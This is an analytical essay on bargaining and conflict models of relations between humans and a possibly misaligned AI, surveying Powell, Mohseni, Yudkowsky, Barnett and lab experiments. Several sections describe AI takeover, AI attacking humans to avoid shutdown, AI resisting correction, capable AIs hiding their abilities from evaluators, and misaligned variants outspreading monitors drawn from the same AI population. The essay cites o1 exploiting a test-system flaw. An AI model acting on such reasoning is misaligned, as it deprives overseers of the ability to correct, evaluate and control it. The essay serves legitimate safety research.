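Both rules assume that the two sides reach a deal. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* drops that assumption for bargaining between two AIs. Each AI can commit in advance to a procedure, such as demanding everything if the other would give in and otherwise accepting no less than half. Bargaining fails if they commit to incompatible demands, for example if one insists on 50 percent and the other on 70.

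DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. An AI with a 90 percent chance of winning could then commit to leaving humans barely more than 8 percent, whichever bargaining rule would otherwise apply. But the same ability might let the AI make credible promises about the future, which humans would need if it were still getting stronger.

### When the stronger side is still growing

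In the earlier example of the commitment problem, an AI's chance of winning is about to rise from 50 to 90 percent. Whether humans are better off fighting now depends on how many periods follow the rise. Fighting now gives them an expected 40 percent of what is available in every period. If they wait, the AI could give them everything in the current period but might leave them only 8 percent in each later one.

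With one later period, humans wait, because waiting is worth 1.08 to them and fighting is worth 0.8. Adding a second later period makes them fight, because fighting is then worth 1.2 and waiting 1.16.

In this example the AI takes all the savings from peace once it is strong. Powell instead lets the declining side make the offers, so humans would keep 28 percent in each later period. They would then fight only if there were at least six later periods. With six, fighting would be worth 2.8 and waiting 2.68. Better terms for humans therefore increase the number of later periods needed to make fighting the better choice, but they do not rule it out.

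Powell derives a condition for players who care about later periods almost as much as the present one. If war destroys a fraction *d* of everything, the declining side fights when the rise in its rival's chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − *d*, is greater than *d*. The rise has to be more than 25 percentage points if war destroys 20 percent of everything, but just over one point is enough if it destroys 1 percent. If war destroys half, no rise is large enough.

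How fast the AI grows matters as well as how strong it becomes. Suppose humans value each year at 90 percent of the year before, and will keep 28 percent once the AI reaches a 90 percent chance of winning. If the AI reaches that strength in one year, peace is worth as much to humans as a steady 35 percent, which is less than the 40 percent they expect from fighting now. If it takes two years to reach the same strength, humans can keep everything for both years, so peace is worth a steady 42 percent and they do better to wait.

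Whether a rise is fast enough to make humans fight depends on how patient they are. If they valued each year at 99 percent of the one before, the same rise would have to take 19 years before they preferred to wait. Powell's condition covers only the change from one period to the next, so it can miss a slow rise that becomes large over many periods. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) likewise report in *Economics of Conflict* that longer time horizons can lead to war, because a victory can change the two sides' positions far into the future in a way that short-term settlements do not. People who care most about the long-run future would therefore have the strongest reason to fight early, as long as they still had a good chance of winning.

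The two sides may also bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as strategic territory. Powell describes a 1996 model by Fearon in which the weaker side concedes step by step and never fights, as long as each concession changes the odds only slightly. War can break out if a single concession makes the odds jump. In Powell's version, with *d* at 0.2, the jump again has to be at least 25 points. Goldstein's example of humans permitting an AI to improve itself seems to fit this model. Humans might refuse a large increase in capability but grant the same increase in small steps, and end up with almost nothing without ever having a good reason to fight.

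### Wars that need some doubt about the outcome

The 25-point threshold also applies to other causes of war. Powell considers a first-strike advantage, where each side is more likely to win if it attacks first than if it is attacked first. With *d* at 0.2, peace breaks down if striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 points. In an otherwise even contest, that means the first attacker wins more than 62.5 percent of the time.

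Uncertainty about the AI's strength can have a similar effect. Suppose humans think the AI is equally likely to have a 30 percent or a 70 percent chance of winning. An offer of 56 percent would satisfy the AI in either case and leave humans with 44 percent. An offer of 24 percent would satisfy only the weaker AI, but humans would get 50 percent on average, even allowing for a war half the time, so they make the low offer. When the two types of AI are equally likely, the low offer gives humans more on average whenever the types' chances of winning are more than 25 points apart.

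At this level of destruction, preventive wars, surprise attacks and miscalculated offers all require a gap of more than 25 points, which is impossible if the AI is certain to have at least a 75 percent chance of winning. All three therefore require the AI's victory to be in some doubt. Models of rough parity may thus be a reasonable guide to when war would break out, even if they are a poor guide to how an AI might take over without one.

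But the less a war would destroy, the less uncertainty it takes to cause one. If war destroys only 1 percent of everything, a rise in the AI's chance of winning from 97 to 99 percent can be enough to make patient humans fight. As an AI grows stronger, these causes of war disappear only if the remaining human chance of winning shrinks to roughly *d*, the share that war destroys, or less. An AI strong enough to win easily might also make *d* so small that the human chance never falls that low.

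Some other reasons for war grow stronger as the sides become less equal. Powell points out that many models ignore the cost of staying armed. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. Suppose an AI has only a 10 percent chance of winning, war destroys 20 percent of what is at stake, and humans can keep everything as long as they pay to contain the AI. War is then worth 72 percent of the total to humans, so they do better by fighting if containment costs more than 28 percent of the total in each period. At even odds, they do better by fighting only if containment costs more than 60 percent.

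The rule that a deal always exists has an exception when victory would help a government stay in power, because the government might then gain from a war that is bad for its country. Suppose the ruling faction takes 80 percent of whatever its side has, and its chance of staying in power is 50 percent without a war and 90 percent after a victory. If war destroys 20 percent of everything, then by Powell's formula, no deal is acceptable to both this faction and the enemy once the faction's side has more than about a 52 percent chance of winning. A human government in this position might attack an AI that it could have bargained with.

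Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari conclude in *A Theory of Power Wars* that the main driver of war is a mismatch between military and political power. Powell similarly calls a state dissatisfied if it would get more from war than it has now. An AI with an even chance of winning and no right to own anything is dissatisfied. An AI with a 90 percent chance of winning that already controls 80 percent of everything is not, because war is worth only 72 percent to it. Equal strength can therefore be more dangerous than very unequal strength if one side owns nothing.

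### From resources to odds of winning

In all these examples, the odds are simply given. Economists who study conflict often derive them from the resources that each side puts into fighting, using a formula called a contest function. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, discusses the most common one. If the two sides commit resources *C*₁ and *C*₂, then

*p*₁/*p*₂ = (*C*₁/*C*₂)^*m*.

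The exponent *m* measures how decisive a lead in resources is. A side with three times its rival's resources wins 63 percent of the time if *m* is 0.5, 75 percent if *m* is 1, and 96 percent if *m* is 3. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a derivation in which a higher *m* means luck has less effect on the result.

With a third of the AI's resources and *d* at 0.2, humans could expect a deal worth 20 to 40 percent of everything if the exponent *m* is 1, but only about 3 to 23 percent if *m* is 3. Two analysts who agree on how many computers, factories and soldiers each side has could therefore still disagree about whether the sides are at parity.

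The sides may also differ in how well they use their resources. The contest function in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya 2025) includes a term for advantages such as better military technology or favourable geography. Suppose such an advantage would let an AI win 90 percent of the time with equal resources. If *m* is 1, the AI needs only a ninth of the humans' resources to have an even chance. If *m* is 3, it needs about half. The same advantage therefore offsets a smaller gap in resources when conflict is more decisive.

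Hirshleifer also proposes a function in which the odds of winning depend on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio. It suits conflicts in which the losers have places to hide, information is poor or the winners get tired. With one of Hirshleifer's parameter values, a side with 30 units beats a side with 10 units 69 percent of the time, but a side with 300 beats a side with 100 more than 99.9 percent of the time. Under the ratio formula, the odds are the same in both cases. If humans and an AI both had ten times the resources, rough parity could therefore survive under the ratio formula but vanish under the difference formula.

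The choice of formula also affects whether a side ever gives up. Under the ratio formula, a side that commits nothing to the fight loses everything to an opponent that commits anything, so both sides always commit something. Under the difference formula, a side may do better by committing nothing. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The second side commits nothing and still keeps about 7 percent of the prize.

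### The paradox of power

A side may spend only part of its resources on fighting. Hirshleifer used the term "paradox of power" for the finding that a poorer side often does better against a richer one than their resources would suggest. *The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022) models each side as dividing its resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and the contest function determines each side's share.

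Suppose one side has 75 units of resources and the other has 25, *m* is 1, and each unit put into production yields one unit of output. Each side does best by spending 25 units on fighting. That leaves the poorer side with nothing to put into production, while the richer side produces 50 units. The two sides split this output equally, so each gets 25.

The equality ends when the poorer side has too few resources to match what the richer side puts into fighting. With resources of 90 and 10, the poorer side puts all 10 into fighting and the richer side puts in about 22. The richer side then gets 68 percent of the output, a much smaller advantage than its nine-to-one lead in resources. The poorer side ends up with more than twice what it started with.

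The poorer side does worse when conflict is more decisive, meaning *m* is higher. If *m* is 3, each side wants to spend 37.5 of the combined 100 in resources on fighting. Once the richer side has more than five thirds of what the other has, the poorer side has less than 37.5 in total, and the two no longer split the output equally. At 75 to 25, the richer side gets 72 percent of the output instead of half.

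The size of the prize also matters. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* consider two nations fighting over something neither yet owns. If they are equally good at fighting, *m* is 1, and the prize is worth no more than four times the poorer nation's resources, each commits resources worth a quarter of the prize and makes a net gain of another quarter, regardless of its wealth. If the prize is instead worth more than four times the richer nation's resources, both commit everything they have, and their rewards are proportional to their resources.

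The winner of a war between humans and a misaligned AI might control everything for a very long time, and that control would probably be worth far more than four times what either side owned at the start. In that case, the paradox would not protect a small AI early on or outnumbered humans later. It is more likely to apply to limited disputes, such as a contest over one region's electricity supply.

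A poor side may also be unable to put everything into fighting, because people have to eat and computers need electricity. According to *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), anarchy lasts only if conflict is not very decisive and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, attributes this result partly to treating each side as a single actor. When the model includes the difficulty of getting a group's members to act together, fighting and production can continue side by side even if conflict is very decisive. So a two-player model may exaggerate how quickly one side's lead would turn into complete dominance.

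### Which results need rough parity

| Result | Robust to asymmetry? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Some deal exists that both sides prefer to war | Yes | War must destroy something, and those who decide on war must bear its costs |
| Humans keep a large share in a deal | No | The AI's chance of winning, and what war would cost each side |
| The two sides split everything equally | Only to small differences in the odds, and only if war is an outside option | Equal patience and equal ability to make commitments |
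| A fast-growing AI provokes a preventive war | Partly | The AI's chance of winning must still have room to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*) |
| First-strike advantages or uncertainty lead to war | Partly | The outcome must still be in enough doubt, though less doubt is enough when war is cheap |
| The cost of containing a rival leads to war | Yes, and the stronger side has more reason to attack | Containment must cost more than the stronger side expects to lose by fighting |
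| The poorer side does as well as the richer one | No | A moderate gap in resources, a conflict that is not very decisive and a limited prize |

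## Models in which the AI becomes far stronger than humans

If an AI were certain to win a war and the war would destroy nothing, the bargaining range would shrink to a single point at which humans get nothing. David Hume (1751) discussed a similar case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone "feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought that the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could own nothing, because they would have to give up whatever we wanted. Our dealings with them would not count as society, "which supposes a degree of equality".

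### Why cooperation might need rough equality

Hume held that rules of justice exist because they are useful. If everything were abundant, nobody would need property, and in a severe famine people would stop respecting it. Between these extremes, each person gains more from other people's restraint than they lose through their own. But someone who can take anything without risk gains nothing from the restraint of the weak, so they have no selfish reason to show restraint in return. Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* (1980) that Hume's earlier *Treatise* listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as conditions of justice. The *Enquiry* added a limit on inequality.

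Any theory that explains cooperation by what each side gains from it seems to need a similar condition. In standard bargaining models of war, the weaker side's share depends on its chance of winning and on the destruction that a deal avoids, but Hume's creatures have no chance of winning and can't destroy anything.

Hume also noticed that people can misjudge who is in this position. Europeans imagined themselves so superior to Native Americans that they dropped all restraints of justice, "and even of humanity". Goldstein expects some humans to make a similar mistake about AI by treating their own victory as certain.

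One reply is that strong parties can enforce rules on each other that protect the weak. *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (Sugden, 2019) describes a game that the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf uses to support this reply. In each round, one member of a group of workers falls ill, and the others decide whether to contribute to a collection for him. A worker who fails to contribute when the rules require it loses the right to receive help until he next contributes. A few members can never contribute, but the rules always entitle them to receive help. If everyone else follows these rules, each able worker does best to follow them too, because he would lose his own insurance if he refused to help a weak member.

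Sugden accepts that such a rule could last, but denies that mutual advantage explains it. He argues that two self-interested people would never agree to help each other if one of them could never give help, so the others must include the weak out of humanity. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the claim that such theories cannot protect the weak, which a single example refutes, from the claim that they do not guarantee protection. The second claim seems right here, because a rule that left out the weak could last just as well.

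If humans were the weak members, this kind of protection would require several AIs that needed one another's help, because nobody could punish a single dominant AI for breaking the rules.

### How long trade can keep humans as well off as before

Mohseni models the change from an AI that needs people to one that does not, and asks whether a peaceful deal would leave humans better off than they were before AI, not just better off than if bargaining failed.

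The two sides divide one unit of resources. Before AI, humans have all of it, which gives them a payoff of about 0.63. AI then makes resources more productive in human hands, so humans can reach the same payoff with less. If resources become five times as productive, humans need a share of 0.2. The model's other main parameters are:

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability, *κ* | How much the AI achieves of its own goal per unit of resources |
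| Independence, *θ* | The fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human cooperation |
| Alignment, *α* | The weight that the AI's choices give to human welfare, from 0 to 1 |
| Human cost of conflict | The fraction of their old payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| AI's cost of conflict | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its maximum output |

Another parameter represents the AI's bargaining power, which covers advantages such as patience and speed. If bargaining fails, the two sides may stop cooperating without going to war, and the AI might then outbid humans for land and energy.

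An AI with an alignment of zero gives humans resources only as payment for their cooperation. Trade can then leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

*θ* < 1 − (the share humans need).

This assumes that humans need at least as much to regain their old standard as to keep working. With a needed share of 0.2, independence must stay below 0.8. Suppose the AI has a capability of 10 and an independence of 0.7. It produces 7 if it works alone with all the resources, and 8 if it leaves humans a fifth of them and they cooperate. If its independence is 0.8, it produces 8 either way and gains nothing from the deal. Raising its capability to 1,000 multiplies these outputs by 100, so the limit stays the same.

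When this condition holds, a mutually beneficial deal is possible, but the two sides may reach a different one. Suppose humans would lose half their old payoff if bargaining failed, and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. The AI can then offer them barely more than half their old payoff, even if it could produce nothing without them. Humans would accept because refusing would leave them slightly worse off.

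Mohseni also gives an example in which capability, independence and bargaining power rise together. Humans in this example need a third of all resources, so the limit on independence is about 0.67. But trade stops keeping them above their old standard when independence is only about 0.34, when the AI would still lose about two thirds of its productivity without them. The exact figure depends on the chosen parameters, but the example shows that humans could lose out while the AI was far from independent.

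The result also limits how much humans can gain from comparative advantage. Comparative advantage implies that human work adds something to the AI's output, but that contribution may be smaller than what humans need. If independence is 0.95, human cooperation adds 5 percent of the AI's potential output, and humans who need 20 percent of that output cannot get it through trade.

Thompson (2025) is more hopeful. In its model, a grasping superintelligence does not take everything, under "surprisingly weak conditions". If several such AIs exist, humans can flee from one to another, which forces the AIs to compete for them. A single AI has a stake in what humans produce, so it gains more by taxing them than by ruining them. Even an AI with no long-term stake may trade with humans if they can withhold their future output.

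All three mechanisms work only if human output is worth having. In Mohseni's model, competition between AIs can raise the human share only as far as 1 − *θ*, which falls to zero as the AIs become independent. Thompson asks whether an AI would refrain from taking everything, while Mohseni asks whether humans would be as well off as before. If an AI taxed humans heavily, Thompson's condition could be met even though Mohseni's was not.

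Humans might still be able to hurt an AI that did not need them. If humans need a fifth of all resources, they can keep that share only if they could destroy more than a fifth of a fully independent AI's maximum output. Humans who could destroy 10 units would keep their share against an AI that can produce 40, but not against one that can produce 60. Mohseni does not call this arrangement mutualism, because the AI would be better off if humans did not exist.

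### How much an independent AI would have to care

If the AI is fully independent and humans cannot hurt it, they can regain their old standard only if the AI gives some weight to their welfare. Leaving them the share they need costs the AI *κ* times that share in goal output, and gives them a payoff of 0.63. The AI's alignment must therefore be at least

*κx* / (*κx* + 0.63),

where *x* is the share that humans need. With *x* at 0.2, the minimum is about 0.76 at a capability of 10 and 0.997 at 1,000. This is a lower bound for any way of dividing the resources. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the requirement rises to about 0.84 and 0.998.

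The numbers have no meaning outside the model, because they depend on the units it uses for the two payoffs. Mohseni claims more generally that the requirement approaches perfect alignment as the AI's capability grows. This claim also assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that as the AI becomes more capable, its gain from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to what humans would gain from the same unit.

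Economic growth could undermine this premise. Suppose capability rises from 10 to 1,000 and human productivity also rises a hundredfold, from 5 to 500. Humans then need a share of only 0.002, and the minimum alignment stays at 0.76. Mohseni accepts this point but doubts that human needs can shrink indefinitely, because people require land, food and energy.

Mohseni also ran the model with more than 16,000 combinations of parameters. About 42 percent of the combinations required near-perfect alignment (at least 0.9) when the value of the AI's goal output grew with capability, and none did when it didn't. Trade alone was enough in about 37 percent of combinations in both cases. These percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose to sample and are not probabilities, but they show how much the need for near-perfect alignment depends on insatiable goals.

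When developers copy and modify AIs, even sufficient alignment might not last if the variants that keep the most resources spread fastest. Suppose aligned variants leave humans 20 percent of resources. Misaligned variants spread unless they expect to lose at least that much in penalties. If monitors catch half of them and confiscate half the resources of each one they catch, the expected penalty of 25 percent is enough to stop the spread. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. In this example, once misaligned variants make up more than a fifth of the population, they take over the population.

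### Decisions during the transition

A declining side has reason to act before its rival grows stronger. In Mohseni's version of this commitment problem, humans can halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI, which keeps the current deal in place without a war. They do so whenever they expect the later deal to be worse for them. Halting can be wasteful, because both sides might prefer some later division that the AI cannot credibly promise.

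In a worked example, capability rises from 2 to 100, and Mohseni varies how much independence and bargaining power the AI will have afterwards. Humans wastefully halt the transition in 65 percent of cases if the AI does not care about them at all, and in 86 percent if its alignment is 0.8. At 0.8, the AI already gives humans all the resources in the first period, so they have more to lose by letting the transition continue. The figure falls to 43 percent at an alignment of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. Partial alignment can thus give humans more reason to halt the transition.

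A binding promise would solve the problem, but the AI might later outwit whoever enforced it. The terms would also depend on each side's bargaining power when the promise was made. Mohseni therefore recommends making such commitments while humans can still halt the transition.

Humans also have to know when to halt an AI. Suppose they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, but such AIs are rare enough that humans let apparently weak ones continue. If continuing is worth 100 to a capable AI and evaluators detect concealment 90 percent of the time, hiding its abilities has an expected benefit of 10, so the AI gains overall whenever the drawbacks of hiding are smaller than that. In the model's equilibrium, every highly capable AI hides its abilities, whether or not it is aligned. A low test score is therefore weak evidence of low capability, and concealment is not evidence of misalignment.

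Humans might therefore believe they were at rough parity with an AI long after it had overtaken them. An overwhelming advantage would be no easier to recognise than a small one if the AI had reason to hide it. This result assumes that humans decide when to halt based on capability alone, a rule Mohseni advises against because it rewards concealment.

Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, because it may learn to do all human work and robots may take over the supply chain for computing. But if new tasks for humans keep appearing, the AI may continue to depend on humans. Mohseni also assumes that growing capability gives the AI more bargaining power, increases humans' losses from conflict and reduces the AI's own losses. Because these are assumptions, the model can show what happens if humans lose their leverage, but it can't show that they will lose it.

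### Why a far stronger AI might have no reason to bargain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues informally for similar conclusions in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He is answering people who think superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors wouldn't necessarily leave a gap for Earth, even though it would lose very little by doing so, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He compares this to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who wouldn't necessarily give a stranger $77, even though that is an equally small share of his $170 billion fortune.

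Yudkowsky argues that humans could not rely on comparative advantage to buy sunlight from a far stronger AI, because the theory assumes that both sides continue to exist and does not show that trading is more profitable than taking the other side's resources. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay.

This argument holds only if the AI always wants more. Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting that is commercial. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Training on harder problems also rewards persistence. In a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model, the software it was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the software itself and obtained the answer. This is evidence of persistence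 at a task set by humans, which is quite different from wanting all the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky also argues that if an AI's goals have many parts, only one has to be insatiable for the AI to always want more.

Mohseni's formula gives a rough idea of how much the AI would have to care about humans for the gap to appear. If humans needed only Earth's fraction of the sunlight, the minimum alignment would be less than one in a million at a capability of 1,000, and about 0.88 at a capability of 10 billion. The size of the Sun could therefore save humans if the AI cared about them slightly and its own uses for the light were not too valuable. As Yudkowsky argues, no amount of spare sunlight would help if the AI did not care about them at all.

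Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that an indifferent AI could use both the Sun and the living things on Earth, as long as the biosphere held more energy than it took to collect. He also gives a reason for killing humans that is unrelated to resources. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival. This reason depends on humans retaining some power, and an AI could perhaps remove the danger by taking away their advanced chips instead.

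### Whether an AI that needs nothing would leave humans alone

Matthew Barnett, who defends legal rights for AIs in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), agrees in the discussion below the essay that harming humans would become easier for AIs as they took over the economy, but he thinks it would also become less important to them. Most people today have no reason to fight hunter-gatherers, who control very little. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies might have a reason to oppose them.

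One objection is that humans destroy wild animals' habitats without regarding the animals as enemies. Barnett expects AIs to treat humans better than this because humans can negotiate and keep agreements, and might enhance their abilities to keep up. AIs might also adopt norms against harming weaker agents, since each AI could expect stronger successors. This resembles Vanderschraaf's game, where the strong protect the weak under an arrangement that also insures the strong.

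History makes the hunter-gatherer comparison less reassuring. Farmers and states took much of the land where hunter-gatherers once lived, often because they wanted it and not because its inhabitants threatened them. Barnett expects fear of human retaliation to restrain AIs in the short run, and human irrelevance to restrain them in the long run. This leaves a dangerous period in between, when humans might no longer be able to retaliate effectively but still control enough to be worth removing.

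One commenter objects that a deal with a much stronger AI would amount to extortion. As the AIs had less to lose from war and humans had less to offer, the deal would get worse for humans, until the AIs offered them a painless death in return for not resisting, which would still technically be better for both sides than a war. Barnett replies that extortion would probably not leave humans worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would make the economy so much larger that people could still retire comfortably.

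A larger economy makes such a retirement affordable, but Mohseni's model shows that growth gives an uncaring, independent AI no reason to pay for one. Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's case, that if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from humans, humans lose nothing when bargaining fails. They therefore disagree largely about whether the AI would want the same land, energy and materials as humans.

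Humans may also want to keep the ability to correct the AI. Mohseni shows that if nothing could compensate humans for losing this ability, some alignment is necessary even when the AI's goals are easy to satisfy. An AI that cares little about humans would resist correction, and the more effective the correction, the more the AI would have to care about humans to accept it.

### When the off-switch is the motive

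In Saklakov's model of confrontation, where any takeover attempt succeeds, the AI's only reason to attack is to remove the risk that humans will shut it down. It gains nothing from taking human resources, because it earns the same reward per time step before and after a takeover.

In the paper's main example, the AI faces a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step. If the risk were zero, cooperating would be worth 100 to the AI and attacking would be worth 99 minus any losses from the takeover, so it would never attack. At any risk below about 0.01 percent per step, it would prefer to cooperate even if a takeover caused it no losses.

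On this reading, the model partly supports Barnett, because humans who cannot threaten the AI give it no reason to fight. But this is only because the model leaves out any other benefit of taking over. If control of human resources raised the AI's reward by 10 percent, and the AI gave up less than about nine steps' worth of reward to take over, it would attack even without a shutdown risk, and the model would support Yudkowsky instead.

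Saklakov also lets humans respond. If the AI would lose nothing by attacking humans who trusted it, trust cannot be an equilibrium, and humans try to shut the AI down first. Peace is possible only if the AI would be worse off after a successful takeover.

This part of the analysis assumes a less powerful AI than it first appears to. The AI is certain to win if it attacks humans who trust it, but humans can still switch it off if they act first. Striking first is therefore a very large advantage, which is also a cause of war in models of rough parity. An AI that could defeat humans whoever moved first would have little to fear from an off-switch, so this model would give it little reason to attack.

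### Which conclusions survive

The case for using trade to prevent war weakens most. In Salib and Goldstein's trade game, the AI gains more from 1,667 exchanges than from a successful surprise attack. If the AI became so independent that it gained only 0.03 from each exchange instead of 3, it would need about 167,000. Legal rights would not change this unless breaking the law also left the AI much worse off. Mohseni points out that if the law still bound the AI after humans had lost their leverage, another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself would have to enforce it, so humans would still depend on alignment.

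The prediction that both sides will attack by default also fails, and whether the AI still attacks depends on its motives. An AI that wants everything humans own has even more reason to attack once it can do so with little loss to itself, but one that cares only about avoiding shutdown may no longer have any reason to.

Some deal is still better for both sides than conflict, as long as the AI would lose something by fighting. If a fully independent and uncaring AI would lose 1 percent of its maximum output in a conflict, it would give up to 1 percent of all resources to avoid one. That share may be far too little to keep humans at their old standard of living, or it may be plenty if AI has made resources more than a hundred times as productive.

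Models of the commitment problem remain the most applicable when the AI becomes far stronger than humans, because they concern the period before it does. Humans can halt the transition, or insist on a binding promise, only while they still have leverage. Assuming rough parity may therefore be useful for analysing those decisions, provided that humans recognise this period while they can still act.

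## Laboratory experiments on unequal bargaining power

Under the Nash solution, a side that would get £1 more if talks failed gets 50p more from a deal. Economists can test this by having people divide real money and varying what each person receives if they fail to agree.

### Whether shares follow power

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, found that people respond to changes in disagreement payoffs, the amounts they receive if they fail to agree, only about half as much as theory predicts. Each person's disagreement payoff was a random 5 to 45 percent of the money being divided, and both people knew both amounts. Some pairs played a demand game, in which both people name an amount at the same time and get only their disagreement payoffs if the demands exceed the money available. Other pairs could exchange offers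 freely until time ran out. The response was about 40 percent of the predicted size in the demand game and 60 percent in free bargaining. Moderate changes in the stakes did not alter the result.

Nobody in that experiment could get as much as half the money by refusing a deal, so an equal split always left both people better off than no deal. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had 176 people at the University of Aberdeen bargain in pairs over £10. Participants earned their disagreement payoffs, the money they would get without a deal, by converting strings of letters into numbers at 15p a string. Some people got much shorter strings than others, and in about a quarter of pairs one person earned more than £5, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal.

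| | Demand game | Free bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| **Response, as a share of the Nash prediction** | | |
| Neither person can get over half by refusing | 27% | 67% |
| One person can | 70% | 82% |
| **Equal splits, as a share of agreements** | | |
| Neither person can get over half by refusing | 54% | 42% |
| One person can | 5% | 8% |

Equal splits almost disappeared once one person could get more than half by walking away. If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, an AI would expect more from fighting than from an equal split once its chance of winning passed 62.5 percent. The human habit of splitting equally might therefore hide small departures from parity, but it would probably offer little protection against a much stronger AI.

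This closely resembles the outside-option principle, under which the split stays equal until one side could get more than half by fighting. But below the halfway point, that principle predicts no response, whereas people in free bargaining showed two thirds of the response that the Nash solution predicts. Above the halfway point, the experiment can't distinguish the outside-option principle from the Nash solution, because it measures the sum of the effects of a person's own disagreement payoff and the opponent's, and both rules predict the same sum.

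People sometimes agree to an equal split even when it costs one of them money. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which some people accepted half although they could have had about 80 percent by refusing. They bargained face to face and had to sign a joint record of their agreement, so embarrassment may explain much of the result.

### Why people split equally, and whether an AI would

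People may choose an equal split because they think it is fair, or because it is the most obvious guess about what the other person will ask for. Some evidence supports both explanations. Anbarci and Feltovich showed in their earlier paper that standard models of self-interested bargainers can't account for the weak response, even if the bargainers dislike risk. A simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can. Guessing seems to matter too, since people relied on equal splits more in the demand game, where they couldn't adjust their demands to each other.

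A misaligned AI that placed no weight on human welfare would have no reason to split equally out of fairness. But if it guessed that humans would demand half no matter what, it would do best to demand the other half, as long as it expected less than half from a war. In the example above, this reason also disappears once the AI's chance of winning passes 62.5 percent.

The human sense of fairness might influence even an AI that did not share it. Suppose the AI has a 90 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything, so war is worth 72 percent of the original total to the AI and 8 percent to humans. Humans who cared only about their expected share would accept an offer of 10 percent. But suppose resentment would make them reject 10 percent two thirds of the time, while they would always accept 20 percent. The AI would then average 78 percent by offering 10 and get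 80 percent by offering 20, so it would offer 20. Resentment gets humans a better offer only if the AI would lose a substantial amount by fighting. If war were worth 98 percent to the AI, it would never offer humans more than 2 percent, however resentful they were.

### Whether unequal sides fight more

People sometimes reject offers that are better than fighting. In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015), 288 students in Munich bargained in pairs over a prize worth about €11. Pairs who failed to agree fought by buying what were in effect lottery tickets for the prize. In the near-equal version, tickets cost the stronger player 4 points and the weaker player 5, which should give the stronger player a 56 percent chance of winning. In the unequal version, they cost 2 and 7, which should give the stronger player a 78 percent chance. Everyone played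 30 rounds, with opponents and roles changing at random.

Half of the students could only accept or reject a proposed split, which followed the Nash solution. The others played a demand game. The table gives the percentage of pairs who ended up fighting:

| | Near-equal power | Unequal power |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed split | 34% | 36% |
| Own demands | 27% | 53% |

Standard bargaining theory implies that the balance of power affects the terms of a deal but not whether the two sides reach one. In this experiment, this prediction held only when someone else proposed the terms, and even then about a third of pairs fought.

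When players made their own demands, 46 percent of near-equal pairs agreed on an equal split, compared with less than 1 percent of unequal pairs. But the lack of an obvious split seems to explain little of why unequal pairs fought more. When Herbst and colleagues suggested the Nash split to unequal pairs without imposing it, the rate of fighting only fell from 53 to 51 percent. Fights between unequal pairs also used up less of the prize than fights between near-equal pairs (41 percent compared with 56 percent), so unequal pairs had less to gain from peace.

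The weaker players caused most of the fights over proposed splits. In the unequal version, they rejected 33 percent of proposals, while the stronger players rejected 9 percent. A weaker player who rejected a split gave up 122 points for a fight that should have been worth about 27. Herbst and colleagues suggest that some people dislike ending up behind their opponent, and fighting was the weaker player's only chance of ending up ahead. In a separate test with near-equal power and a proposed equal split, most of the refusals came from the stronger players.

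This is fairly direct evidence about how humans might react to a stronger AI's offer, although 122 points were worth only about €2.40. Weaker players could express resentment by refusing without losing much money, and they refused less often in later rounds, rejecting about 20 percent of proposals.

They may also have misjudged their chances. The students had an on-screen calculator for trying out different numbers of tickets, and their entries give a rough idea of the odds they expected. In the unequal version, the weaker players seem to have expected to win 42 percent of the time and the stronger players 60 percent, compared with 22 and 78 percent in theory. Not everyone used the calculator, and the weaker players' real chances were probably higher than 22 percent because they bought more tickets than theory predicts. Still, both sides seem to have thought they were closer to parity than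 they were. Goldstein expects wars when each side is too optimistic about its own chances, but the two estimates add up to only 102 percent, so such optimism probably did not cause many of the fights.

When unequal pairs agreed on their own demands, the stronger player got 312 points on average, slightly less than the 319 that stronger players averaged by fighting. The weaker player got 178 points, compared with about 3 from fighting. The weaker player therefore received all the gains from peace, as the outside-option principle predicts. But the averages of 312 and 178 cover only pairs who reached a deal, and stronger players who demanded more were more likely to end up fighting.

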